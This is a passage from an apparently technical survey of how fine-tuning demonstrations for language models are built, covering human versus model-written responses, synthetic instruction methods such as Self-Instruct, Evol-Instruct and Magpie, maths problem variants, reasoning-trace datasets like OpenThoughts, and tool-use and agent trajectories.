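Testing whether human responses are worth their price requires keeping the prompts fixed and changing only who answers. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, did this with five datasets of maths, code and common-sense questions with worked solutions written by people. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions, and trained two small chat models on each version.

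Mistral-7B solved 20.6% of new algebra problems after training on 1,000 human solutions, and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's. The effect on other skills was larger. Its accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, was 41.3% before any of this training, 26.4% after training on the human algebra solutions, and 55.3% after training on GPT-4's. There were exceptions, mostly with Llama 2 13B, the other model trained. For example, it did slightly better on GSM8K after training on the human algebra solutions than after training on those from GPT-4 or the second model that wrote solutions.

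Longer step-by-step solutions from GPT-4 gave only 23.9% on algebra, so more detailed explanations do not seem to account for the difference. Ren and colleagues think the text's familiarity to the model being trained matters. They measure this by perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by the probability the model gave it. Human solutions had consistently higher perplexity than those by any of the models.

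Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested this more directly. They had a model answer each training question up to 32 times, kept the responses that agreed with the known solution, and trained the same model on them. Using the model's own responses removes any advantage from a stronger teacher. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct as percentage changes from its scores before training. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and MATH is the set of competition problems.

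| Training data | Skill trained, MBPP | Other skills | Skill trained, MATH | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | −2.2% | −34.7% | −17.8% | −14.1% |
| The model's own correct solutions | +1.6% | +3.1% | +9.6% | +0.3% |
| Human solutions, surprising tokens left out of the loss | +3.2% | −0.2% | +6.4% | −0.3% |

In the last row, Wu and colleagues kept the human text but ignored every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning that the model had given it a probability below 0.4. This excluded roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens and removed nearly all the damage. The damage therefore comes from a minority of words to which the model gave a low probability, rather than from human authorship itself. These words add most to the SFT loss and so change the weights most.

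Forgetting also depends on training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that models forget badly once the learning rate, the size of each training step, passes a threshold. Suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. The gap between human and model text may be smaller under those settings.

Both experiments scored answers by checking results, which avoids model judges' known bias toward model-written responses. When *HREF* (2024) asked several model judges to compare human and model responses directly, all of them strongly preferred the model's. But both experiments began with models that were already assistants and used terse solutions to problems with a right answer, so they provide little evidence about whether a careful writer's letter or story is a worse example for a base model than GPT-4's.

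### Old prompts with new responses

Human prompts have stayed useful for longer. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues took LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million logged conversations between users and 25 models, and kept only the first message of each. After removing toxic conversations and duplicates, they had 453,889 prompts, which they used to generate new responses from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 6.82 on MT-Bench when trained on these responses, compared with 4.15 when trained on the best of the logged responses, which dated from mid-2023.

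They then compared the users' prompts with model-written ones from a dataset called Magpie, using the same model to answer both sets. With 49,052 records each, the users' prompts led to a score of 6.20 and Magpie's to 5.61. With 200,000 each and a different model answering, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. Models wrote the responses on both sides, so a judge's preference for model text can't explain the difference. However, OLMo 2 13B did better overall with a multi-turn version of Magpie, although the users' prompts gave it a higher score on the first turn.

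Newer mixtures reuse several of the early collections. Tülu 3's demonstration data, from late 2024, includes FLAN, No Robots, OASST1, Aya and WildChat, but not Dolly or ShareGPT. Lambert and colleagues kept responses that people or leading models had written and used GPT-4o to generate the others. Olmo 3, from 2025, still takes prompts from FLAN and WildChat. Its reasoning models need demonstrations with written-out reasoning, which ChatGPT's logged responses don't contain, so newer models answered the WildChat prompts again.

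## How do models generate demonstrations?

Developers can take prompts from chat logs only if they run a popular chatbot or can use someone else's logs. From late 2022, researchers had models write the prompts as well as the responses. This is cheap, but a model repeatedly given the same request for new tasks tends to return close copies of a few. The main methods differ in the starting material they give the model.

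### Self-Instruct

For *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) and their labmates wrote a starting pool of 175 tasks, each with an instruction and a worked example. A program then repeated four steps with the base GPT-3 model.

1. **New instructions.** The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and lists them as Task 1 to Task 8. GPT-3 continues the list from Task 9.
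2. **Sorting.** GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. **Examples.** For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the output. For classification it picks the answer first and writes an input to fit, because otherwise it favours one answer. When it had to invent sentences for a grammar check, for instance, it usually wrote correct ones.
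4. **Filtering.** The program drops instructions that mention images or graphs, outputs that repeat the input, and examples that give different outputs for the same input. It also rejects any instruction that is too similar to one already in the pool. The rest join the pool.

The similarity test uses ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers also use to score summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the score is

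$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The test catches repeated wording much better than repeated tasks. Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea". The new instruction "Write a short story about the sea" shares six of its seven words, so it scores 12/14, or 0.86. That is above the cut-off of 0.7, so the program rejects it. "Compose some verse describing the ocean" shares only "the" and scores 2/13, or 0.15, so the program accepts it, even though it asks for almost the same thing as the poem instruction.

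The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600 in fees. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 records. In that sample, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and 54% of the records were valid in every part.

Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 had generated the data itself, so it can't have picked up abilities from a stronger model. Before fine-tuning, it mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. Much of the gain probably came from learning the format, which a model can learn even from responses whose content is wrong. But content also mattered, since performance on a separate set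 of practical requests improved by 10% when a stronger InstructGPT model rewrote the outputs.

*Unnatural Instructions* (2022) uses a similar process with only 15 hand-written examples. Each prompt contains three of them, and the model writes a fourth. This produced 68,478 examples, which a model then reworded to make 240,670. Wang and colleagues point out that this was distillation, because the generator was already an InstructGPT model.

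### Alpaca and Evol-Instruct

Stanford's Alpaca, from March 2023, also used a stronger teacher. According to *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), its developers used the 175 seed tasks and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions. They simplified the process by treating classification like any other task and generating one example per instruction.

Most of Alpaca's prompts are easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which has ChatGPT rewrite them to be harder. In each round, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction. Five of these make the instruction more demanding:

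- add a constraint
- go deeper into the subject
- make it more specific
- require more reasoning steps
- add data, such as a table or code, for the response to work with

ChatGPT is allowed to add only 10 to 20 words at a time, so that difficulty rises gradually. With the sixth prompt, ChatGPT writes a completely new instruction in the same field but on a rarer topic.

ChatGPT then answers the new instruction. The program rejects the rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing, or if it contains leftovers such as "rewritten prompt". It also rejects the rewrite if the response is under 80 words and contains "sorry", since ChatGPT probably couldn't answer. After a rejection, the original instruction goes back into the pool for another try. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into 250,000 and took 624,000 requests to OpenAI's service.

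The team trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 70,000 of these records, the same as the number of ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna. Human annotators preferred the new model to Vicuna by 12.4 percentage points on the team's own test set and 3.8 on Vicuna's. They preferred ChatGPT to the new model overall, by 40.8% to 28.0%, but preferred the new model on the hardest requests, by 42.9% to 35.0%. That last result is suspicious because this much smaller model learned to copy responses that ChatGPT wrote. The annotators may have been rewarding something other than correctness.

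Later versions change the rewriting method. *Tag-Evol* (2025), for example, gives the model tags to work into each instruction and controls the difficulty through the number of tags. It also cites a finding that small models are better than large ones at producing varied rewrites.

### Conversations and personas

*Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) generated whole conversations by giving ChatGPT a question from Quora or Stack Overflow as the topic and having it write both the user's and the assistant's turns in one transcript. This produced 111,500 conversations for about $100. Generating one turn at a time would have cost much more, because each request has to include the conversation so far. However, ChatGPT writes shorter turns when it generates the whole transcript at once. For a later version, a second ChatGPT rewrote the assistant's turns one by one, and the average turn in the Quora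 conversations became roughly four times as long.

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) describes UltraChat, a dataset of about a million conversations in which a separate copy of ChatGPT wrote each speaker's turns. The developers used the names of people, places and things from Wikipedia to cover more topics.

Simulated users are easier to please than real ones. In the sample that Xu, Guo and colleagues print, a user with a Google Play account problem asks three clear follow-up questions about the assistant's advice and never gets confused or annoyed.

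A persona is a short description of a person. Developers add one to a request so that the model writes something that person might ask. Tencent AI Lab built Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas derived from web text, according to *Polypersona* (2025). The public release described in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) has 200,000. Lambert and colleagues used about 250,000 personas to generate maths, coding and instruction-following prompts for Tülu 3.

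Personas from the web presumably over-represent the kinds of people the web describes. Nemotron-Personas bases its personas on census and administrative statistics instead. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the Allen Institute used the US edition of Nemotron-Personas to generate about 220,000 verified records for each of Olmo 3's SFT mixtures for reasoning models.

The table shows four of these methods applied to the same task, emailing a recruiter to turn down a job offer, which comes from the Self-Instruct prompts. The results are invented.

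| Method | What the model receives | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | The task in a list with seven others | Write a note asking a neighbour to keep the noise down. |
| Evol-Instruct | The task and an order to add a constraint | Email a recruiter to turn down a job offer, giving your reason without mentioning pay and leaving the door open for next year. |
| Self-chat, as in Baize | The task as the topic of a conversation | How do I turn down a job offer politely? (Later: Should I phone instead?) |
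| Persona | The task and a description of a nurse with offers from two hospitals | Help me email the smaller hospital to say I'm taking the other job because it has fewer night shifts. |

### Back-translation

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with answers and had a model write the questions. They took the answers from web pages, which may contain good answers to questions that nobody wrote down. *Agentic Large Language Models* traces the idea to machine translation, where researchers create training pairs by translating sentences into another language and back.

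*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) gives the steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model on a small set of demonstrations, such as OASST1, with the two sides swapped, so that it predicts the prompt from the response.
2. Extract passages from a large web crawl and have this model write a prompt for each.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the base model on the same demonstrations in the normal direction.
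4. Have the second model score each new pair from 1 to 5, and keep only those that score 5.

The resulting data is written partly by a model and partly by people. After two rounds, the fine-tuned LLaMA model beat all other LLaMA models that didn't use distillation on the Alpaca leaderboard. The scoring step was critical, especially as the amount of data grew.

The facts and phrasing in this kind of data come from the web rather than from a model, but *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) criticises web-based methods for giving developers little control over topics and difficulty. A web passage may also make a poor chat response. For a related dataset, MAmmoTH2, researchers extracted 10 million question-and-answer pairs from web pages and had them refined before use.

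### Magpie

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) needs no starting tasks. It gives an already fine-tuned model only the part of the chat template that opens the user's turn, and the model continues with a plausible user prompt and an end marker. *Magpie* then gives the model that prompt in the usual way and records its response.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that this works even when fine-tuning leaves the prompt tokens out of the loss, as it usually does. The result is a little surprising. They suspect that the models have implicitly memorised what prompts look like, but they leave the question open.

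Magpie used Llama 3 8B Instruct to generate three million records (Magpie-Air) and the 70-billion-parameter version to generate one million (Magpie-Pro). The estimated cost per thousand records was $0.12 for Magpie-Air and $1.10 for Magpie-Pro. Nearly all the computing time was spent generating responses. For Magpie-Air, the prompts took about an hour and a half and the responses took 50 hours.

To compare datasets, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on each one. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure the percentage of the fine-tuned model's responses that a GPT model preferred to those of a GPT-4 model, and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for response length. MMLU and GSM8K questions have fixed answers.

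| Fine-tuning data | Records | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 65.6 | 42.9 |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 65.2 | 50.6 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 66.0 | 48.8 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 64.3 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own data (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 | 67.8 | 71.7 |

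Magpie scores far higher than the other public datasets when models judge the responses, but no higher on tests with fixed answers. Evol-Instruct scores below ShareGPT, the reverse of the *WizardLM* result, although the base model and dataset sizes are different here. Magpie's GSM8K score is low because few of its prompts involve maths or reasoning. Adding 150,000 records on these subjects, generated by steering the model with a system prompt, raised the score to 63.1.

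These datasets differ in size and in the model that wrote the responses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the generation method. For a more even comparison, Xu, Jiang and colleagues ran Self-Instruct with Llama 3 8B Instruct and took 100,000 records from each method. The model fine-tuned on Self-Instruct data scored 7.2 on AlpacaEval 2, and the one fine-tuned on Magpie data scored 20.2. They found that the Self-Instruct prompts mostly copied the patterns of the seed tasks. Some of the gap may also come from the responses, because Self-Instruct gets them by having the model continue a list of worked examples, while Magpie uses the normal chat format.

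Another of their experiments suggests that responses matter a lot. They kept the Magpie-Air prompts but had Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model of similar ability, write the responses. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by about a third, from 22.7 to 15.0, though they call the drop slight and conclude that Magpie depends little on the model that responds. The score may have fallen because the original responses came from a model in the same family as the one being trained, and so were closer to its own output. Ren and colleagues' results also suggest this.

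Magpie's prompts mostly did worse than real users' prompts in the experiments by Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, but developers continue to use the method. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) used it to generate data for a coding model, and *LongMagpie* (2025) extends it to questions about long documents.

### New problems from old ones

For maths, developers can generate variants of existing problems and check them against known answers. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built the MetaMathQA dataset this way in *MetaMath*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the training problems from GSM8K and MATH. In one problem, James buys five 4-pound packs of beef at $5.50 per pound, and the answer is the total he paid, $110.

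- **New answers:** GPT-3.5 solves the original problem several times, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies.
- **Rephrasing:** GPT-3.5 rewords the question and solves the new version.
- **Reversal:** the problem now gives the $110 and hides another number. James buys x packs, and the task is to find x.

A reversed problem either turns the original question into a statement ("He paid $110") before asking for x, or keeps the question and adds its answer at the end. The researchers kept a solution only if it reached the known answer, which is 110 for the first two types and 5 for the reversed problem. This check also removes many rewordings that accidentally changed the problem. The final dataset has 155,000 records with new answers, 130,000 rephrased questions and 110,000 reversed ones.

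Llama 2 7B scored 41.6% on GSM8K after training on the original solutions. New answers to the same questions raised the score to 59.6%, and all the GSM8K variants together raised it to 64.4%. Adding the MATH variants raised it to 66.5%.

Adding more varied data improved the model more than adding data of the same kind. With 80,000 new answers already in the training data, another 20,000 raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Adding 20,000 rephrased questions instead raised it by 0.4 points, and adding 20,000 reversed questions raised it by 2.3 or 2.6 points, depending on how they were reversed. Adding about 47,000 records from an earlier dataset of generated solutions made the model worse.

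Training on 7,473 generated solutions with wrong final answers gave 43.6% accuracy, slightly more than training on the same number of original solutions with correct answers. The same number of generated solutions with correct answers gave 52.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that some steps in the wrong solutions were still right. They also found that MetaMathQA's text had much lower perplexity for the model than the original solutions, which fits the previous section's results on familiar text.

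### Repetition and narrowing

Generated data becomes repetitive because a model tends to imitate the form of examples in its prompt, and without examples it returns to its most probable outputs. Methods like Self-Instruct also put generated tasks into later prompts, which can reinforce a bias. Wang and colleagues found that performance almost stopped improving when they trained on more than 16,000 of their 52,000 instructions.

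One way to reduce repetition is to filter prompts by their embeddings, which can catch some of the paraphrases that ROUGE-L misses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. How many paraphrases the filter catches depends on its cut-off. Magpie's filters require only that a prompt's distance from its nearest neighbour be greater than zero, which removes exact repeats but lets close paraphrases through.

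Another option is to raise the model's temperature setting, which makes less probable words more likely to appear. Xu, Jiang and colleagues generated Magpie's prompts at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25. Higher values made the prompts much more varied and somewhat harder, but slightly lowered their quality. For responses, they had the model always choose the most probable word.

Filtering and temperature can only work with what the model tends to produce, so developers also vary the material in each request. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the model lists topics, a program removes the duplicates, and the model then writes instructions for each topic. Developers can also bring in material from outside the model by adding personas, Wikipedia names or web passages to the requests. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary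 of Instruction Sets* tags the data by subject, finds where the trained model is weak, and generates more data in those areas.

None of these methods guarantees varied responses. Using many personas can vary the questions, but if one model writes all the answers, the student model still learns one style.

### Does imitation only copy style?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case against training on a stronger model's outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from ShareGPT, Discord chatbots and a public set of ChatGPT answers. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which.

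The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on MMLU, Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge) and a coding test. Using a larger base model improved results, but adding more fine-tuning data did not.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. The base model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and training on the full dataset raised this to 81%. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the fine-tuned model's explanation of a machine-learning algorithm had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without the right expertise could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as theirs.

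The researchers also tried a narrower dataset. They gave ChatGPT ten questions and answers from the Natural Questions validation set and had it generate 6,000 more like them. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. So imitation worked for a specific task, and Gudibande and colleagues were pessimistic only about broad imitation. They concluded that closing the gap with ChatGPT would take better base models or an "unwieldy amount of imitation data". They also warned that training a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

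Later results support their findings about style and knowledge. In the comparison of datasets for Llama 3 8B, the models trained on public data differed by a factor of three in their AlpacaEval 2 scores but by at most two points on MMLU.

Later work has overturned the earlier conclusion that imitation does little for problem solving and coding. Training Llama 2 7B on MetaMathQA, which came out four months later, raised its GSM8K score 25 points above what it reached with the original solutions. Llama 2 70B scored 82.3%, slightly more than the 80.8% of its teacher, GPT-3.5 Turbo. MetaMathQA covered only maths, but since 2025, datasets of written-out reasoning such as OpenThoughts have brought large gains in both maths and coding.

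The amount of data is no longer an obstacle either. Magpie-Air has 1.28 billion tokens, more than eight times as many as the largest dataset in the 2023 study, and the researchers estimate it would cost about $360 to generate. But size alone achieves little. Using all three million Magpie-Air records instead of 300,000 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only one point. Unlike the ChatGPT conversations, MetaMathQA's records concentrated on one kind of problem, and the researchers had checked the answers.

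## How are demonstrations of reasoning and tool use built?

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works on a problem, before it answers the user. A trace can contain calculations, checks, abandoned attempts and corrections, and it usually sits between two markers so that software can separate it from the answer. The solutions in MetaMathQA are short explanations, but traces can be more than 10,000 tokens long. A reasoning demonstration consists of a question, a trace and an answer, and SFT trains the student on both the trace and the answer.

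Demonstrations are far less useful without the reasoning trace. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 57.7% on GSM8K after training on a teacher's traces, and 5.2% after training on final answers alone. Some of this gap is probably because the model trained on answers alone learned to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

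### The datasets that followed DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose traces users could read, along with smaller models trained on such traces by SFT alone. These showed that a small model could learn to reason well from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning of its own, and many researchers tried to match them with public data. Some projects collected questions from forums and programming contests and had a reasoning model answer them. Others, such as s1 and LIMO, hand-picked about 1,000 hard problems.

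*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenThoughts, one of the largest of these efforts. Its datasets grew from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million over four releases. The seven-billion-parameter models trained on each release in turn scored 14.3%, 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0% on AIME 2024, a 30-question American school maths competition.

These methods need a teacher that shows its reasoning, but some of the strongest models now hide theirs. When the reasoning is hidden, *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the teacher's answer and generates a new trace for it in the style of the student's model family. According to the same paper, training on synthetic traces from an earlier method, Trace Inversion, could beat training on answers alone, and sometimes even training on the original traces. Trace Inversion's results on coding were weaker, which its developers linked to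 mismatches in style and format.

### The six steps behind OpenThoughts3

For the last of the four datasets, OpenThoughts3 (June 2025), Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments. Each time, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of maths, coding and science. They worked through six steps in order, separately for each subject, and generally carried the best option forward. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers until the final step, where they compared teacher models.

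| Step | One of the comparisons | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find questions | Best and worst of 27 sources of coding questions | 38.8 and 21.6 |
| 2. Mix sources | The best two coding sources and the best 16 | 41.3 and 36.4 |
| 3. Filter questions | Maths questions that draw the longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini, and random ones | 41.9 and 35.2 |
| 4. Remove duplicates and repeat | Science questions with 16 answers each and with one | 36.2 and 35.0 |
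| 5. Filter answers | Maths answers that a GPT model judged correct, and random ones | 40.0 and 41.6 |
| 6. Choose the teacher | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 for maths | 44.2 and 41.6 |

The choice of questions made the biggest difference, but whether people or models wrote them mattered little. Training on the best source of generated questions gave a score of 58.8 on the maths tests, compared with 58.5 for the best human-written source.

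One source of questions worked best for maths, and two for coding and for science. Guha and colleagues concluded that quality matters more than diversity. However, they added sources in order of rank, so every larger mix also contained worse questions. The experiment shows only that variety didn't make up for weaker sources.

The researchers filtered questions by keeping those that a model rated hardest or answered at greatest length. Keeping the hardest coding questions raised the overall average from 39.7 to 43.0. But the score on coding tests was 27.7, slightly below the 28.6 for random questions, so the whole gain came from maths and science. Such gains may disappear in a mixed dataset. In another experiment, models trained on two different coding datasets scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers added the same science data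 to each dataset, the resulting models both scored 52.7.

Sampling 16 answers per question means that 31,600 examples cover only about 2,000 questions. At this fixed size, sampling 16 answers did slightly better than single answers for science and coding and slightly worse for maths, where it scored 40.1 compared with 41.7. Its main benefit is that it allows a larger dataset when good questions are scarce. With 16 answers each, about 53,000 questions are enough for the 850,000 maths examples in OpenThoughts3.

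QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was a better teacher than R1 in all three subjects, although its own average over 12 tests was lower (64.2 against 65.3). The result surprised researchers perhaps more than it should have, given that the averages were close and QwQ was slightly ahead on AIME. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a clearer example of a strong model that teaches badly. It matched R1's score on AIME 2024, but its maths student averaged 49.0 on the maths tests, compared with 64.8 for R1's. QwQ may also have had an advantage because the student was a Qwen model too, which would fit the earlier findings on familiar text.

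Training on shorter traces lowered test scores. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples with an average length of 11,593 tokens and cut the parts where the model reconsiders its work, which they identified by phrases such as "but wait". The average length fell to 328 tokens, and the average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. When they instead removed only the examples longer than 8,192 tokens, the average score was 42.3, though the dataset was also smaller.

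The final dataset has 850,000 maths, 250,000 coding and 100,000 science examples, all with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, 53.7% on GPQA Diamond and 51.7% on recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 38.0%, 33.2% and 34.5%.

Those were the best results for an open-data model of that size in mid-2025, but newer models have since scored higher. When Ettinger and colleagues tested models on AIME 2025 later that year, OpenThinker3-7B scored 57.2%, their own seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think 64.6%, and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B 73.1%. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think reached 78.1%. In 2026 the OpenThoughts project moved on to agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer.

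Models that score high on competition problems can still fail in odd ways on simple ones. Guha and colleagues tested several distilled models on versions of simple word problems that all required the same reasoning. The earlier OpenThinker-32B solved two of the versions almost every time and another almost never.

### Does it help to remove wrong answers?

Many developers check generated answers and discard the wrong ones, as Guha and colleagues did for maths and coding in an earlier release. For OpenThoughts3, they tested whether this was worthwhile. They generated 63,200 answers in each subject, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. They compared this with training on 31,600 answers chosen at random and with training on all 63,200.

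None of the filters clearly beat training on everything. For maths, even the random half did better than the answers a GPT model had judged correct. For coding, though, most filters beat the random half. The best filter scored 42.3, compared with 39.8 for the random half and 42.2 for the full set, but it selected answers that resembled R1's rather than GPT-4o-mini's and did not check correctness. A developer who has already paid for the answers may therefore as well train on all of them.

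One likely reason checking doesn't help more is that checkers make mistakes. Guha and colleagues filtered the earlier dataset with Math-Verify, a program that extracts and compares final answers, and kept 83,000 examples. A model trained on these scored 82.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 89.0% for a model trained on the 114,000 examples that a language model had accepted. Removing proofs, which have no final number to compare, also made the model worse.

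Checking also removes a larger share of hard questions than easy ones. R1 answered over 75% of the easiest maths questions correctly but less than 57% of the hardest, so a perfect checker would discard under 25% of its answers to the easiest questions and over 43% of its answers to the hardest. Step 3 suggests that hard questions are often the most useful.

A trace with a wrong answer can also contain plenty of sound reasoning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared training on correct and incorrect long traces and found that correctness was not the main bottleneck. But for MetaMathQA's short solutions, correct answers worked clearly better than wrong ones. Length could explain the difference, because one mistake spoils more of a short solution than of a long trace.

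Correct answers don't guarantee sound reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited the individual steps of a model's medical reasoning before and after distillation. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the error rate among steps with a clear verdict was 22.1% before distillation and 37.5% after it. A filter that checks only final answers would accept all of these traces.

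Ettinger and colleagues did filter answers for Olmo 3. For one large set of Python problems, they had QwQ-32B write up to 16 responses per prompt and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. They also used programs to check responses to prompts with precise instructions, such as a word limit. But about a third of their reasoning demonstrations are maths examples from OpenThoughts3, for which they describe only completing or discarding unfinished traces.

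The two projects therefore conflict less than they seem to. Sampling up to 16 responses also let Ettinger and colleagues drop wrong answers without necessarily losing the question. Their published experiments don't isolate the effect of filtering. When they replaced the OpenThoughts3 coding examples in a small mix with their tested Python set, the average over nine benchmarks fell from 39.2 to 36.9. One coding score rose and the other fell. The swap changed the questions as well as the checking, so the checking may not have caused the drop.

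The effect of checking may also depend on the student's size. With the earlier OpenThoughts data, checking lowered the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.1 to 64.5. Current evidence suggests that checking is reasonable for a large student when the checker is reliable and extra answers are easy to generate, but that there is little reason to discard data for a small one.

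### Records of tool use

A tool is a function that outside software runs when the model calls it, such as a web search or a database lookup. A tool-use record starts with definitions of the available functions, usually in the system prompt. For example, one function might take a city and a date and return a weather forecast, and the user might ask whether to take an umbrella to Bergen tomorrow. The assistant first outputs a call to the function with "Bergen" and tomorrow's date. The forecast of rain then appears in the record under a separate role for the environment, meaning the software the model interacts with. Finally, the assistant tells the user to take an umbrella. The whole sequence of calls, results and messages is called a trajectory.

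Training on such records teaches a model when to call a function, which values to give it and what to do with the result. The records have to use a consistent format. Ettinger and colleagues used one standard for all function definitions and wrote all calls as Python code, and found this crucial for stable tool use. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for maths and web research, found that mismatched formats substantially reduced performance.

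Olmo 3's data for models that answer without a reasoning trace includes 227,579 tool-use examples from three sets. The environment in these sets is either real or simulated by a language model.

| Set | Environment | Trajectories | Different functions | Several calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Real: a database of scientific papers | 22,600 | 8 | 42.3% |
| Web search | Real: Google search and web pages | 6,600 | 3 | 76.1% |
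| SimFC | Simulated | 200,000 | 42,600 | 23.8% |

For the real sets, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 used the tools to answer questions, so the records contain genuine results and errors. For SimFC, GPT models wrote entire trajectories, including the user's requests and the results of the calls. This makes it easy to cover thousands of functions without building or running them, but success is harder to check because a made-up result can't show whether the call would have worked. Some SimFC records leave out the necessary tool or information to teach the model to decline.

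The finished seven-billion-parameter model scored 79.3% on factual questions with web search, about the same as Qwen3 8B at 79.0%. Although its training data included many simulated functions, the model scored 49.8%, compared with 60.2% for Qwen3 8B, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model picks the right functions and values.

### Agent trajectories

Agents need longer demonstrations. To fix a bug, for example, an agent may have to read files, run commands, edit the code and test it, with each step depending on the result of the last. Developers record another model doing such tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where mistakes do no harm.

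Dataset developers often use tests to check whether an agent succeeded. In datasets such as SWE-Smith, each task starts with a real software project in a container, a packaged copy with everything needed to run it. The dataset's developers find or create a faulty version that fails some of the project's tests, then describe the problem in words. The agent succeeds if the failing tests pass. *ZGCM-1* describes a collection of 22,309 trajectories from command-line tasks, of which 15,748 passed an automatic check.

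In June 2026, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues released 100,000 trajectories and the results of more than 100 experiments in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. They note that most earlier public datasets, including SWE-Smith and Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal, each targeted a single benchmark. For each main experiment, they generated 10,000 trajectories, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, and tested the model on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and two sets of command-line tasks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0.

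As with reasoning data, the source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores on the bug-fixing tasks ranged from 0% to about 32%. SWE-Smith gave the best result there, while questions from SuperUser, a forum about computer problems, gave the best result on Terminal-Bench. Models trained on SWE-Smith alone scored 30.7% on bug fixing and 4.5% on Terminal-Bench. Mixing the best four sources helped on balance, raising the Terminal-Bench score to 8.2% while lowering the bug-fixing score to 29.3%.

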